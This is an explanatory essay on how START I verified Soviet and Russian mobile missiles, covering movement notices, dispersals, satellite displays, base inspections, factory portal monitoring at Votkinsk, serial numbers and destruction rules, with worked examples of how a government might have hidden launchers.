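How soon an analyst could judge a satellite photograph depended on what it showed. A truck carrying a launch canister outside all deployment areas was almost certainly a deployed launcher, because START I treated a canister as holding a missile from the time it left the plant that loaded it, and launchers with training models could not leave their training facilities. The main exception was a canister left over from a flight test. Unless a crisis dispersal had just begun, notice of the launcher's relocation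 should already have been on file.

If the photograph instead shows a launcher without a canister, the launcher may be in transit. A transit under way on 1 June can last until 1 July at the latest, and the owner has until 3 July to report it. The analyst may therefore be unable to tell a legal shipment from an illegal one for up to 32 days. If no report matches the photograph by 3 July, the launcher's presence needs another explanation.

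The standard makeup of a missile train did not cover all of its cars, so two legal trains could differ in length. If a train departed from the standard makeup on a journey, the owner had to send an additional notice within 24 hours after a routine movement or 48 hours after a relocation. The notice gave the dates, the parts of the route and the numbers of launchers and supporting cars. If an analyst had seen a train with two launchers on a line where a three-launcher train was supposed to be traveling, the analyst could use the notice to establish whether it was the same train with a car missing or a different one.

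All of these notices came from the government under suspicion, which would not announce the movements of a secret launcher. A satellite or an inspector had to find the launcher first. The notices then helped by leaving fewer innocent explanations for it.

A government could also have cheated under cover of a genuine notice. In the example, Russia could have sent a secret second truck along the same route a few hours behind the declared one. A photograph showing both trucks would have exposed the cheating, but photographs of one truck at a time, taken on different days, might not have. Suppose the reported positions for 8 and 12 June are 400 kilometers apart, and the declared truck can drive 300 kilometers a day. On 10 June, if the roads allowed, that truck could have been as much as 570 kilometers to either side of the straight line between the two positions. A picture of the secret truck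 anywhere near the route that day would fit the declared journey. Positions reported four days apart were therefore a strict check only on photographs taken close to the reported times.

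## Exercise and operational dispersals

The restricted areas made launchers easy to count but easy to destroy. If all of Russia's SS-25s had been inside their restricted areas in July 1998, a few dozen accurate warheads, one per area, might have destroyed them. The launchers were worth their cost only if they could leave before an attack, all at once if necessary, so their crews had to practice leaving.

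START I allowed exercise dispersals, in which launchers left their bases for training, and operational dispersals, in which they left because of a crisis. During an operational dispersal, their government could suspend much of the treaty's monitoring. Articles XIII and XIV contain the main rules, and the notification protocol gives the deadlines for notices. The Federation of American Scientists hosts copies of both the treaty and the protocol.

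| | Exercise dispersal | Operational dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At most two in any two calendar years | No limit |
| Length | At most 30 days | No limit |
| Range of trucks | Their deployment area | No geographical limit |
| Notice of the start | Within 18 hours after it, with the bases involved | Within 18 hours after it, with the reasons |
| Notice of the end | Within 8 hours after it | No deadline |
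| Inspections and displays | Barred at the bases involved | The government may suspend them everywhere |
| Trucks at the end | In their restricted areas, or individually accounted for | In their deployment areas, or relocating |
| Extra checks afterward | Inspection of up to 40 percent of the bases involved | Two additional displays |

Both start notices came after the launchers had left, presumably because with advance warning an attacker would have known how long he had to strike them at their bases. A truck averaging 40 kilometers an hour can drive 720 kilometers in 18 hours, more than the width of the largest deployment area. But the delay also meant that an American analyst who found a base's restricted areas empty might have had to wait most of a day to learn whether Russia was holding an exercise or preparing for war.

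### Practicing the departure

The limit of two exercises applied to the whole country, so a government could not disperse launchers from a different base every month to keep part of its force always closed to inspectors. It could hold two 30-day exercises in a row, but if both fell in 1996, it had to wait until January 1998 for the next. A base could therefore spend at most about 8 percent of any two calendar years on exercise dispersals.

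As the US commentary in the Federation of American Scientists copy notes, an exercise dispersal gave trucks no extra freedom of movement, since any number could already be out in the deployment area on an ordinary day. It did prevent inspectors from forcing them back to base. Under the United States Department of State's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, a government normally had 24 hours after inspectors named a base to bring its trucks back, except those in the maintenance facility, on a relocation, or held up by circumstances beyond the government's control. During an exercise, inspectors could not choose the dispersed trucks' base, so crews could stay in the field for the full month.

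Trains gained more, because an exercise let all the Soviet launcher railcars leave their garrisons, where limits would ordinarily have kept a third of them.

A government might have started an exercise to avoid an inspection, so Article XIII barred exercises at any base that inspectors had chosen until they had finished there. It also barred exercises during the first round of inspections, 45 to 165 days after the treaty entered into force, and at any new base until inspectors had had a chance to visit. According to the commentary, these last two rules ensured that the other side knew what a base contained before its launchers dispersed.

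A government with something to hide still had at least 20 hours to declare an exercise at the base it was worried about. Inspectors had to announce their arrival at least 16 hours ahead, and for a routine check of a base's numbers they named the base no sooner than four hours after the expected arrival time. But the government could declare such an exercise only twice in two years, and each one gave the other side a right to count launchers afterward.

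### Counting a base of 36 launchers

By the end of an exercise, every launcher involved had to be back in its restricted area or rail garrison unless the owner accounted for it in the end notice. The notice gave the number that had not returned to each area or garrison. For each of these launchers, the owner had to report where it was and why. If the launcher was a truck, the owner could offer to take inspectors to it instead of sending its coordinates.

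The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* explains that the other side could choose at random up to 40 percent of the bases involved, with at least one for each type of mobile missile that had taken part. Inspectors then checked that the launchers they found at a base, plus those that had not returned, did not exceed the number the owner had declared for that base.

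Suppose a Russian base has 36 launchers in four restricted areas, nine in each, and its exercise ends at noon on 20 June. Three launchers have not returned, two because a flood has cut them off and one because it has a broken axle. Russia sends the end notice at 20:00, the latest time allowed. It reports two launchers missing from one area, one from another and none from the other two areas. It gives the coordinates of the two launchers cut off by the flood and offers to drive inspectors to the third.

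The United States has until 20:00 on 22 June to name the base for inspection, or until four hours after its team's expected arrival if that is sooner. What the inspectors can conclude depends on how many launchers they find at the base:

- **33 launchers:** adding the three absent ones gives 36, which matches the declaration.
- **34 launchers:** the total is 37, so Russia has one too many. It cannot explain the extra one by reporting another breakdown, because absent launchers count toward the same 36.
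- **32 launchers:** the total of 35 is within the limit, but one launcher is neither at home nor accounted for, which violates Article XIII.

Russia could defeat this count by leaving a 37th launcher in the forest and not mentioning it. The inspectors would find 33, add the three absent launchers and get the expected 36. Satellites might still expose the extra launcher, because when the exercise ends at noon on 20 June, no launcher from that base can be out on a routine movement. Any launcher photographed in the deployment area at that moment must be one of the three absent launchers, covered by a relocation notice, or extra. Crews can legally set out again an hour later. Since the Americans learn the exact end time only afterward, they have to hope that a satellite happened to photograph the area at the right moment.

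Inspectors can have a substantial chance of finding extra launchers even if they visit only some of the bases. Suppose ten bases take part, all with the same type of missile, and inspectors visit four. If one base has brought home an extra launcher, the inspectors have a 40 percent chance of visiting that base. If three bases have, the chance of visiting at least one of them is 83 percent. The government cannot know in advance which bases it would need to clear of extra launchers.

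New START had no such inspection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* lists the inspection's removal among the changes for mobile missiles, whose bases could still be inspected like those of other systems.

### Leaving in a crisis

An operational dispersal covered all of a country's strategic weapons, including its submarines and bombers, even if only a few missile trucks moved. In the seventh statement of the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*, the two sides agreed to hold operational dispersals only in a crisis, when a government thought it had to act to ensure its strategic forces survived. They also agreed that these dispersals would be rare in practice.

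These statements were legally binding, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, and the two sides needed the seventh because Article XIV let them suspend so many of the treaty's provisions. The seventh statement was still a weak restraint, because each government judged for itself whether its forces were in danger, and the agreement that dispersals would be rare set no numerical limit.

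During the dispersal, a government could suspend inspections, displays, nearly all notices, and the conversion or destruction of its own weapons. It could suspend only some of these, but it had to tell the other side which ones. According to the US commentary, the negotiators selected provisions that could endanger the survival of the forces or reveal militarily significant information.

Several obligations continued even in a crisis. Governments still had to announce missile flight tests, because a nervous adversary could mistake a test for an attack. Foreign monitors stayed at the gates of mobile-missile factories, so a government could not use the dispersal to bring out new missiles uncounted. The treaty's numerical limits and its ban on interfering with satellites also remained in force. If a government stopped destroying weapons, its tally of destroyed weapons stayed the same as at the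 start of the dispersal, so it could not later claim to have destroyed launchers while nobody was watching.

The other government could suspend the same obligations without dispersing its own forces. One side's declaration could therefore end inspections in both countries.

The government that had declared the dispersal also decided when it was over. Notices had to resume within three days after it announced the end, and the right to inspections and displays returned after four. It also had three days from the end date to bring the record up to date, either by sending every notice it had withheld or by sending updated figures in all categories and notices of journeys still under way. According to the commentary, both sides were supposed to end up with the information they would have had without a dispersal. The second option falls somewhat short of this because it shows where launchers ended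 up but omits journeys completed in the meantime.

The checks after a crisis were looser than those after an exercise. Launchers had to be back in their deployment areas but not in their restricted areas, and there was no special inspection to count them. A government just emerging from a crisis would probably have refused to gather all its launchers at coordinates its adversary knew. The other side could request two extra displays within 30 days, but each could cover at most 10 percent of the deployed road-mobile launchers. With 360 in service, the two displays together would have shown no more than 72, and the other side had to check the rest through its ordinary inspections and displays.

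### Launchers already on the move

Some launchers would already have been away from home when a dispersal began. A launcher on a routine movement from a base that joined an exercise became part of the exercise. This made its position clearer, because a routine movement by truck had no time limit, but the exercise had to end within 30 days with the launcher at home or accounted for.

A launcher being relocated from the same base did not become part of the exercise. Its 25-day limit still applied, and the owner still had to report its arrival. Otherwise, a government could have extended a relocation by a month by declaring an exercise partway through.

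An operational dispersal included both launchers, since it covered every strategic weapon the country had. The owner could then delay reporting the relocated launcher's arrival until the dispersal ended. If the launcher was still in transit at that point, the owner had to report the unfinished relocation. Article XIV does not specify whether the 25 days kept running during the crisis.

### Declaring a crisis to hide a violation

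Suppose Russia keeps 20 undeclared SS-25 launchers at a storage depot, and American inspectors have just chosen to inspect it. Russia declares an operational dispersal, cites a border dispute and suspends inspections. It can do this even after an inspection has started, and the interrupted inspection does not count against the American quota. The 20 launchers then leave the depot. Deployed launchers can now be anywhere in the country, so a satellite photograph of one on a remote road is no longer evidence of a violation. The United States can object in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, but Article XIV has no procedure for overruling the declaration or forcing the dispersal to end.

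The trick would be dangerous for Russia. To hide 20 launchers, it would have to tell the United States that it feared for the survival of its nuclear forces. The United States might put its own forces on alert, and it could suspend inspections of American bases in return. Russia would also have to give its reasons within 18 hours, and American officials could check them against world events. A crisis that began just as inspectors reached a depot would make them more suspicious of that depot.

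The dispersal would also only postpone the problem, because the 20 launchers would still be illegal when it ended and Russia would again have to hide them from inspectors and satellites. Russia could avoid this by never ending the dispersal, but that would amount to leaving the treaty without the six months' notice that Article XVII required, and the United States would probably treat it that way.

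These replies are persuasive for an invented crisis but much weaker for a real one, when both sides are already alarmed and declaring a dispersal adds little to the tension. A government could then bring hidden launchers into service, and its adversary could not easily distinguish them from declared launchers that had dispersed to survive. The count would be least reliable when extra missiles mattered most. The negotiators accepted this so that the launchers could survive an attack.

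It is not publicly clear whether either government ever declared an operational dispersal. Dispersal notices fell under the same secrecy rule as relocation notices, so the sender could keep them from the public indefinitely. But a declaration that halted inspections would have been hard to keep out of the news for long, which makes it more likely that neither side ever declared a dispersal.

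## Displays to satellites and inspections at bases

Under START I, each government sent the other a full set of figures every six months, including the number of launchers in each restricted area, and reported most changes within five days. The main ways to check these figures at a missile base were to ask the other government to open the shelter roofs so that satellites could see the launchers, or to send a team to count them.

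### Opening the roofs

Article XII adopted the INF Treaty's open-roof display and called it a display in the open. Suppose Russia has 360 road-mobile launchers, and the United States wants to see a base with 36 of them in four restricted areas. At 22:00 local time on 3 March, the United States sends a request naming the four areas. Article XII allows the request because all four areas belong to one base and its launchers make up no more than 10 percent of the national force.

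By 10:00 the next morning, Russian crews must open the roof of every launcher shelter in the four areas. Each launcher must stand beside its shelter or halfway out of it, without nets or other cover. Everything stays that way until 16:00, which is 18 hours after the request. The Americans choose when to send the request, so they can make those six hours fall in daylight and include a satellite pass.

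Russia had few ways to avoid a display. According to the US commentary in the Federation of American Scientists copy, only bombers could be excused for maintenance, so a crew could not cite a breakdown as a reason to leave a truck indoors. Russia could cancel a display if circumstances beyond its control, perhaps a blizzard, made it impossible. It then had to give the reason and an approximate date for a later display, and the canceled request did not count against the US allowance.

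### How much seven requests could show

Each side could request seven displays a year across trucks, trains and bombers combined, with no more than two at any one road-mobile base. If the United States used all seven requests on trucks and never repeated an area, it could see at most 7 × 10 = 70 percent of the road-mobile force in a year, or 252 of 360 launchers.

The real figure could be lower, because a request covered whole restricted areas. Ten percent of the 288 launchers the Soviet Union had in 1990 is 28.8. If each area held nine launchers, one request could cover only three areas, or 27 launchers, and seven requests could cover 189 launchers, or 66 percent. Read literally, the rule would also have ruled out any display in a country with fewer than 90 launchers grouped nine to an area, because a single area would have exceeded the 10 percent limit.

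Trains were easier to cover. One request could name up to eight parking sites, with no more than two in the same garrison, and crews had to pull each whole train out of its shelter. Russia's 36 missile railcars made up 12 trains of three railcars each. If the trains were divided equally among three garrisons and all were parked there, two requests could show all 12, six at a time. The other five requests could then show 180 trucks. Splitting the requests this way would cover 540 of Russia's 720 mobile warheads, compared with 252 if all seven were used for trucks.

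### What the open roofs left hidden

A display covered only the launchers in the named areas. Article XII did not require crews to recall launchers that were out on routine movements, or to explain where they were. If nine launchers were declared for an area and the satellite showed seven, the other two might have been training in the forest. Ten launchers would have been evidence of a violation, unless a relocation notice accounted for the tenth. A display could therefore reveal an excess but could not confirm that the declared number was right.

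Article XII also did not forbid launchers to leave a restricted area between the request and the display. A crew with an extra launcher had up to 12 hours to drive it out into the deployment area, where they could legally hide it under trees. They would have had to do this every time a request named their restricted area, and a satellite might have photographed the launcher on its way out.

Displays could not reveal a launcher kept away from every declared place. If Russia had hidden 20 launchers in an undeclared warehouse, the United States could have used all seven requests every year and still found the right number of launchers each time. Displays did make it risky to keep extra launchers at the bases, where crews, fuel and repair shops were nearby.

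Displays also depended on the launchers being where the owner had declared them. In an August 2000 statement, which the U.S. State Department published with its treaty documents, American officials described launchers that were kept elsewhere. Russia had declared nine SS-25 launchers for a restricted area at its Drovyanaya base and nine for another at Yoshkar-Ola, but it had run short of money for the shelters and was keeping the launchers in the bases' maintenance facilities. These are almost certainly the launchers that the State Department found in violation in its 2005 report.

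If the United States had asked to see only the maintenance facility, Russia could have shown nine launchers there while nine others stood in the restricted area. The United States therefore accepted a Russian procedure under which any display at the maintenance facility included a simultaneous display of the shelters in the restricted area, including unfinished ones. It planned to review the procedure after about two years and warned that it would stop using it if Russia housed launchers this way anywhere else.

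### Counting launchers on the ground

Data update inspections checked the regular updates. Each side could carry out 15 a year, with no more than two at any one facility. The protocol published by the United States Department of State sets out the timetable, which for the same 36-launcher base could run as follows.

**At 14:00 on 2 June**, the United States announces that a team of up to ten inspectors will land at 06:00 the next day, giving the minimum 16 hours' notice. It gives the point of entry and the inspectors' names but not the site or the type of inspection.

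At 10:00 on 3 June, four hours after landing, the team leader names the base. Russia has until 11:00 to impose a freeze. From then on, no missile or launcher may leave the base's restricted areas or maintenance facility, nor may any container or closed vehicle large enough to hide one, meaning at least 97 percent of the item's size in every dimension. Launchers out in the deployment area must return to the base.

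The trucks' deadline expires at 10:00 on 4 June, and the team must have reached the base by then. In a briefing of up to an hour, the Russian escorts say how many launchers and missiles are present and mark their locations on a site diagram. They must also explain why each missing item is absent and say how many launchers have not returned to each area.

At 11:00 on 4 June, the team leader chooses one of the four restricted areas. Russia must get the inspectors there within five hours, or eight if the area is 100 kilometers or more from the maintenance facility. The freeze continues in the chosen area until the inspectors arrive, and after that launchers can leave only with the inspectors' consent. In the other three areas, the freeze ends at 17:00.

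At the chosen area, inspectors could watch the exits, patrol the perimeter and look inside the shelters. They counted the launchers, checked that nothing undeclared was there, and read the serial number on each missile. If the escorts declared a launcher empty and the inspectors could not confirm this from outside, the inspectors could look in through a maintenance hatch. Only the hosts could use cameras, but inspectors could ask for photographs of an object or building they had questions about, and each side kept a copy.

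The team also inspected the maintenance facility, so trucks there did not have to return to their restricted areas. Trucks being relocated were covered by a notice. If a truck was stranded, Russia could either take inspectors to it or give its coordinates, as it could after an exercise. If Russia gave the coordinates, the inspectors lost the right to read the missile's serial number, but American analysts knew exactly where to point their satellites.

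Inspectors added the reported absences to the launchers they found and compared the total with the declared number, as they did after an exercise. The briefing took place before the team leader chose an area, so the escorts had to commit to figures for all four areas without knowing which one the inspectors would count.

Inspectors counted the launchers in only one of a base's four areas, unless they came after an exercise dispersal, when they could visit all four. If one area held an extra launcher, inspectors who picked an area at random had a 25 percent chance of finding it. Even if the United States had used all 15 inspections on road-mobile bases, at nine launchers per area it would have counted only 135 of the 360 launchers, or 37.5 percent. The same quota also had to cover silos, submarines, bombers and depots.

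### Warheads and canisters

Inspectors also had to confirm that the missiles carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to them. Each side was allowed ten separate inspections a year for this purpose, normally of one missile each. The inspectors picked a launcher from a diagram of a restricted area, and the hosts uncovered the front of its missile but could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. *Annex 1* and the annexes published with it allowed inspectors up to 15 minutes to look from no more than five meters away. A government did not have to recall its launchers for this inspection. If its escorts announced that the base had no missiles, inspectors could search one restricted area to check.

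During an ordinary count, inspectors did not see the missile, because an SS-25 stayed inside its launch canister, the tube it was fired from. They relied on the canister's size to confirm the missile's type. *Annex 1* required the escorts to satisfy inspectors that the canister was the right one for the declared missile. Inspectors could measure the canister only at points the escorts chose, and could not examine it further afterward. The treaty allowed measurements to differ from the declared figure by up to 3 percent.

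The United States and Russia disagreed about how this rule applied to canisters already on a launcher. The U.S. Government's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXIV* (2002) records the practical settlement they reached in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission on 20 March 2002. American inspectors would measure one SS-25 canister a year on a road-mobile launcher, and one a year for each variant of the SS-25 and each new type of mobile missile. They could choose the launcher for each measurement. In return, Russia would supply photographs of the parts that uniquely matched each variant's canister to its launcher. The United States accepted this "without prejudice" to its legal position, which suggests that it had claimed a broader right to measure than Russia would allow.

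With one measurement a year across hundreds of launchers, inspectors would have had far less than a 1 percent chance of measuring a single oversized canister that held a different missile. The photographs probably mattered more, since inspectors who knew which fittings belonged to which variant could check every launcher they saw without measuring it. To pass off a larger missile as an SS-25, Russia would then have had to copy the fittings as well as disguise the canister. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) groups such distinguishing features with displays as ways to make evidence less ambiguous.

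### Looking for a 37th launcher

Displays covered more launchers than inspections did, but inspections examined launchers much more closely. How the two worked together depends on where a cheating government would keep an extra launcher at the 36-launcher base.

| Place of the extra launcher | Display of the whole base | Data update inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Any restricted area, and it stays there | Visible | Found if inspectors choose that area |
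| A restricted area, but it leaves after the warning | Missed unless a satellite sees it outside | Missed if it leaves before the freeze |
| The forest in the deployment area | Looks like a routine movement | Missed by inspectors, but a satellite may expose it |
| An undeclared building | Missed | Missed |

The freeze made it harder to move a launcher out of sight. After a display request, a crew had 12 hours to drive the extra truck away, but once inspectors had named a base, it had at most one hour. The crew could move the truck earlier, during the 20 hours between the announcement and the naming of the base, but Russia would not yet have known where the inspectors were going. To be safe, Russia would have had to move the truck whenever a team might be headed for that base.

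Inspections also helped satellites search the forest. From 10:00 to 17:00 on 4 June, as at the end of an exercise, a launcher photographed there could not be on a routine movement. This time the Americans set the deadline themselves by naming the base, so they could plan their satellite coverage around it. A launcher that stayed under camouflage could still escape notice.

Displays made up for the inspectors' narrow view. A display could cover all four areas at once, including the three that inspectors had not visited. The United States could not request one during an inspection, but could as soon as the team had left. The roofs would be open within 12 hours. If the display showed ten launchers in an area where the escorts had reported nine, Russia would have had to explain where the tenth came from.

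Neither check could find a launcher that went from the factory to an undeclared building and stayed there. To detect such a launcher, the United States needed to know how many missiles Russia had built, so START I also put foreign monitors at the gates of mobile-missile factories.

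## Accounting for missiles from factory to destruction

To catch a missile that never reached a declared base, the START I negotiators set up a record of each mobile missile from the factory gate to its destruction. The method resembles stocktaking in a warehouse:

missiles now = missiles at the start + missiles from the factory − missiles launched − missiles destroyed

Suppose the Americans begin a year with records of 400 SS-25s, deployed and spare. During the year, 12 new ones leave the factory, and Russia launches 4 in flight tests and destroys 18. There should be 390 left. If Russia's figures for all its declared places add up to only 385, five missiles are missing, and the Americans can use serial numbers to identify them.

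Under Article III, in the Federation of American Scientists copy, a missile began to count when it first left its production facility. If a country moved its missiles in separate stages, the first stage counted as the missile, so separate shipment would not have kept a missile out of the total.

### The gate at Votkinsk

The Soviet Union assembled the SS-25 at the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow. American monitors had been at the plant's gate since July 1988 under the INF Treaty. The official history, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, explains that the plant had also assembled the banned SS-20, and that the SS-25 had a similar first stage, canister and railcar. The monitors had the right to X-ray railcars and look inside eight canisters a year to make sure that no SS-20 left in an SS-25 canister.

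Under START I, the monitors had to count the SS-25s. The inspection protocol published by the United States Department of State limited the ways out of the plant. Russia had to keep a fence around it, and anything large enough to be or contain a missile had to leave through one portal with at most one rail line. The plant could have two other road exits, and four staff exits no more than a meter wide. No open tunnel could run under the perimeter. Russia had to tell the monitors before an aircraft landed inside the fence, except in an emergency, and before anyone put up a crane near the boundary.

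The monitors worked outside the plant, where they watched the exits and could patrol the perimeter whenever they liked. The U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to the protocol, sets out the procedure at the portal. A Russian escort had to declare each SS-25 in writing at least 30 minutes before its railcar arrived. The monitors looked inside the car, read the missile's serial number and measured the canister at points the escort chose, but they could not open it.

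Monitors could look more closely at a vehicle that was big enough to hold a missile but was said not to. The escort had to satisfy them that there was no missile inside, and could do so by letting them measure the space, weigh the vehicle or look in. For a canister declared empty, the escort had to open at least one end, take out the contents or have the canister imaged. Even when a railcar left only to reverse direction, two monitors went with it, and nobody could unload it until it had returned.

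It made sense to check the supposedly empty canisters more closely, because a full canister that passed as empty would have been an uncounted missile. Russia would have gained nothing by declaring an empty canister full, since it would then have counted as a missile. The remaining danger was that an SS-25 canister might hold a different missile, perhaps one with more warheads. START I was weaker than the INF Treaty here because it didn't let monitors X-ray a canister declared full. This gap opened only after 31 May 2001, when the INF monitoring that had run alongside START's ended.

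### Thirty people and an X-ray machine

The United States never had more than 30 monitors at Votkinsk, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* (2007), a fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran the operation. They included agency staff and contractors, who watched the gate, maintained the equipment, worked as interpreters and handled supplies. Most stayed for 3, 6 or 18 weeks at a time, and the monitoring went on around the clock.

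*Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, from the same official history, describes how the work began in July 1988. The first team lived in a hotel in the city, patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometer perimeter and measured railcars by hand. The inspectors always worked in pairs. Over the following year, they installed closed-circuit television, traffic gates and infrared sensors that measured the profiles of passing vehicles. Soviet builders put up three dormitories and an office building for the inspectors, and in January 1989 the US Air Force flew in ten planeloads of cargo.

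The X-ray system took longer and caused a serious dispute. On 1 March 1990, before the Soviet side had accepted the system as ready for use, plant officials announced that a missile railcar was leaving. The Americans wanted to X-ray it, and it waited in a building at the gate until 9 March. That day it and two more missile railcars left without being X-rayed, although the Americans did look inside one canister. The monitors could record the departures and object to them, but they could not stop the trains. Secretary of State Baker protested, and the two governments agreed on new operating procedures by the end of the month.

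Under START I, the monitoring country paid most of the costs, including utilities, building materials, site preparation and lighting. The host paid for two telephone lines to the monitors' embassy. It also paid to move the equipment if it changed the plant's perimeter. Besides construction, the main expense was probably keeping 30 people at a remote factory all year.

START monitoring at Votkinsk began in January 1995 and lasted until the treaty expired in December 2009. Including the INF years, American monitors were there for more than 21 years. New START did not continue the monitoring. At Pavlograd in Ukraine, where workers had assembled the SS-24, START monitors stayed only from January to May 1995. Russia had a similar right to monitor the Peacekeeper assembly plant in Utah, but lost it in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that production had ended.

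### What the serial numbers could prevent

A unique identifier was a non-repeating production number that the owner applied to the missile using its own technology. The U.S. Department of State's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* required one on the launch canister of every mobile missile that had a canister. Missiles that left the factory after the treaty was signed in July 1991 also needed a number on the first stage. The owner had to report the two numbers as a pair and could not change them.

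The monitors at Votkinsk learned a new missile's number before the missile passed through the gate. The owner reported the number again after each transit or relocation, and inspectors could read it when they counted missiles at a base or watched the missile being destroyed. Each number therefore had one recorded location at a time, except during a journey or a routine movement.

START I did not require a tamper-proof tag, so a Russian factory could have put the same number on two missiles. Any protection against this came from the record of where each missile was. If inspectors at Base B found a number that belonged to a missile at Base A, and no notice explained the move, Russia would have had to account for it. If both missiles were at Base A, inspectors could see the same number twice. Russia therefore could not use a copied number to add a missile to a declared base without risking discovery.

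Russia could still have kept a second missile, with a perfect copy of a declared missile's serial number, in a secret store and swapped the two from time to time, for instance to service them both at the base. Inspectors would always have found one missile where they expected one. But Russia would first have had to sneak the extra missile past the monitors at Votkinsk or build it at a factory they did not know about, so the usefulness of the serial numbers depended on the count at the factory.

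The second number, on the first stage, made it harder to put a different missile into an old canister. But the canister usually hid it, so inspectors could read it only if it was visible from outside or if the missile came out during its destruction. The 288 SS-25s deployed in September 1990 needed no second number because they predated the signature. For those missiles, inspectors could check the canister but not whether it still held the original missile.

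Launcher trucks had no unique identifiers, so one could replace another of the same type without any change in the records. Inspectors could count the trucks at a base but could not use serial numbers to confirm that these were the same trucks as the year before.

### Caps on spares

A missile sent from a base to a depot became a spare and stayed in the total. The caps were 250 spare missiles, at most 125 of them for trains, and 110 spare mobile launchers, at most 18 of them railcars.

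These caps limited how much a government could add to its force without first breaking the rules on spares. By putting a missile on every spare launcher, Russia could have added 18 SS-24s and 92 SS-25s, or 18 × 10 + 92 = 272 warheads. That would have increased a force already at the 1,100-warhead limit by about 25 percent.

The US government's legal analysis of the treaty, *START I*, points out that the treaty set no similar cap on spare silo missiles. A government would have needed extra silos to use many of them, and satellites could find those.

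The caps also pressured governments to destroy old missiles, because a mobile missile counted toward them until its destruction was complete. Once Russia had 250 spares, it could not move another SS-25 into storage until it had launched or destroyed one, or put one back into service.

### Destroying a missile

The owner had to announce the destruction of a mobile missile 30 days ahead and carry it out at a declared site. Inspectors first read the serial number and measured the canister. If they could not tell what was inside, the owner had to resolve the problem, for instance by letting them look through a hatch or taking the missile out. According to the *START I* analysis, Soviet negotiators said their solid-fuel missiles were dangerous outside their climate-controlled canisters, so the treaty did not require removal every time.

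The inspectors then watched the destruction. The owner had to burn or blow up every stage, unless it had first liquefied and removed the fuel. It also had to crush, flatten, cut up or blow up the nozzles, motor cases and other main parts, and destroy the canister. It could keep the warheads, because START I did not require their destruction.

A flight test also removed a missile from the total. The owner had to give notice of the launch, but inspectors had no right to watch if the owner then destroyed the leftover canister. The canister was of little use by then, and its identifying number belonged to a missile that no longer existed.

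### The SS-23 vehicles that were welded together again

Launchers were harder to destroy permanently than missiles, because a heavy truck is still useful without its missile equipment. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union eliminated its launchers for the SS-23, a shorter-range missile, partly by cutting them. The *START I* analysis reports that the Soviets then welded sections back onto some of the vehicles.

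This was probably an attempt to get more use out of the trucks, since the Soviet side wanted to reuse military equipment for economic purposes. But an observer who had seen part of a truck's frame removed could no longer assume it would stay off. If enough of the launching equipment had also been reinstalled, the Soviet Union could have recovered a launcher it had already subtracted from its total.

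START I let owners keep using the trucks but made the change more lasting. The owner had to destroy the mechanism that raised the missile, the supports that leveled the truck, and the mountings for both. It also had to shorten the chassis by at least 0.78 meters and could not reattach any of the pieces. The ban on reattaching them still applied after the inspectors left, and anyone could later measure a suspicious truck to check whether it was shorter than a launcher.

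The lasting difference mattered because the trucks had no serial numbers, so an inspector who found a rebuilt launcher could not have checked it against a list of destroyed ones. Rebuilding a destroyed missile was much less of a concern, since its fuel had burned and its motor cases were in pieces.

### New launchers in an undeclared driving area

In its 2005 compliance report, the U.S. State Department said that Russia was moving some newly built road-mobile launchers to a "break-in" area more than 60 miles from their factory, presumably to test-drive them, without declaring that they had left the factory.

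Russia should have reported each launcher within five days after it first left the factory. Russia was also not allowed to keep launchers in the driving area, which was not a declared facility. The State Department found that Russia was continuing to violate these rules.

The case exposed a weak point in the accounting, because START I put monitors at the factories that assembled mobile missiles but not at those that built the trucks. The Americans could learn of a new launcher only if Russia reported it or they found it themselves. Until Russia reported these launchers, they were on the road but not counted in the total, as a secret force would have been.

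But the practice has a reasonable innocent explanation, since a manufacturer would want to drive a new heavy truck before delivering it. The United States also discovered the practice, which is some evidence that launchers were hard to drive around unnoticed. Even if Russia had sent some of the launchers to a secret base, they would have needed missiles, and new SS-25s still had to pass the monitors at Votkinsk. The violation therefore weakened the count of launchers much more than the count of missiles.

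The Washington Times (2010) quoted a later State Department report as saying that a number of long-standing compliance issues were unresolved when START expired, and this dispute may have been one of them.

### What a hidden force would have needed

A government that wanted a secret reserve of mobile missiles needed more than the missiles. Each thing it needed could have given it away.

| Need | Where it might have shown |
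|---|---|
| Missiles | At the Votkinsk gate, or at a second assembly plant that Russia would have had to equip and supply in secret |
| First-stage motors | At any place outside the declared motor sites and missile factories |
| Launcher trucks | Outside their factory, or on the road to a place that Russia had not declared |
| Stores | In satellite pictures of a guarded building with large doors and a road or railroad to it |
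| Loading vehicles | In a count of transporter-loaders, which could not exceed 30 in the country, with at most six outside deployment areas and test ranges |
| Crews and training | In unexplained outdoor exercises, or in more trained crews than the declared launchers required |

The rules on motors were meant to make a second assembly plant harder to run. A motor with its nozzle attached is close to a finished first stage, so Article V generally barred such motors from leaving a missile factory except as part of an assembled missile or stage. At factories that made mobile missiles with several warheads, monitors could search vehicles and containers for these motors up to five times a year. START I also allowed suspect-site inspections to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles. Pavlograd became subject to these inspections after its monitors left.

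Crews were probably the least useful clue. A secret unit could have trained on declared launchers at a declared base, where its presence would have looked normal. It would still have had to learn to operate from its own hidden site, but a few indoor rehearsals might have been enough to prepare it to fire its missiles once.

Having to hide all of this for years would have made cheating harder. Suppose each of the six needs carries a 5 percent chance of discovery a year, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one reveals the force is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 percent, in the first year, and 79 percent over five years. The second figure is probably too high for missiles that sit in a shed, because most of the risk comes from building and moving them. But the longer they sit without maintenance and testing, the less their owner can rely on them.

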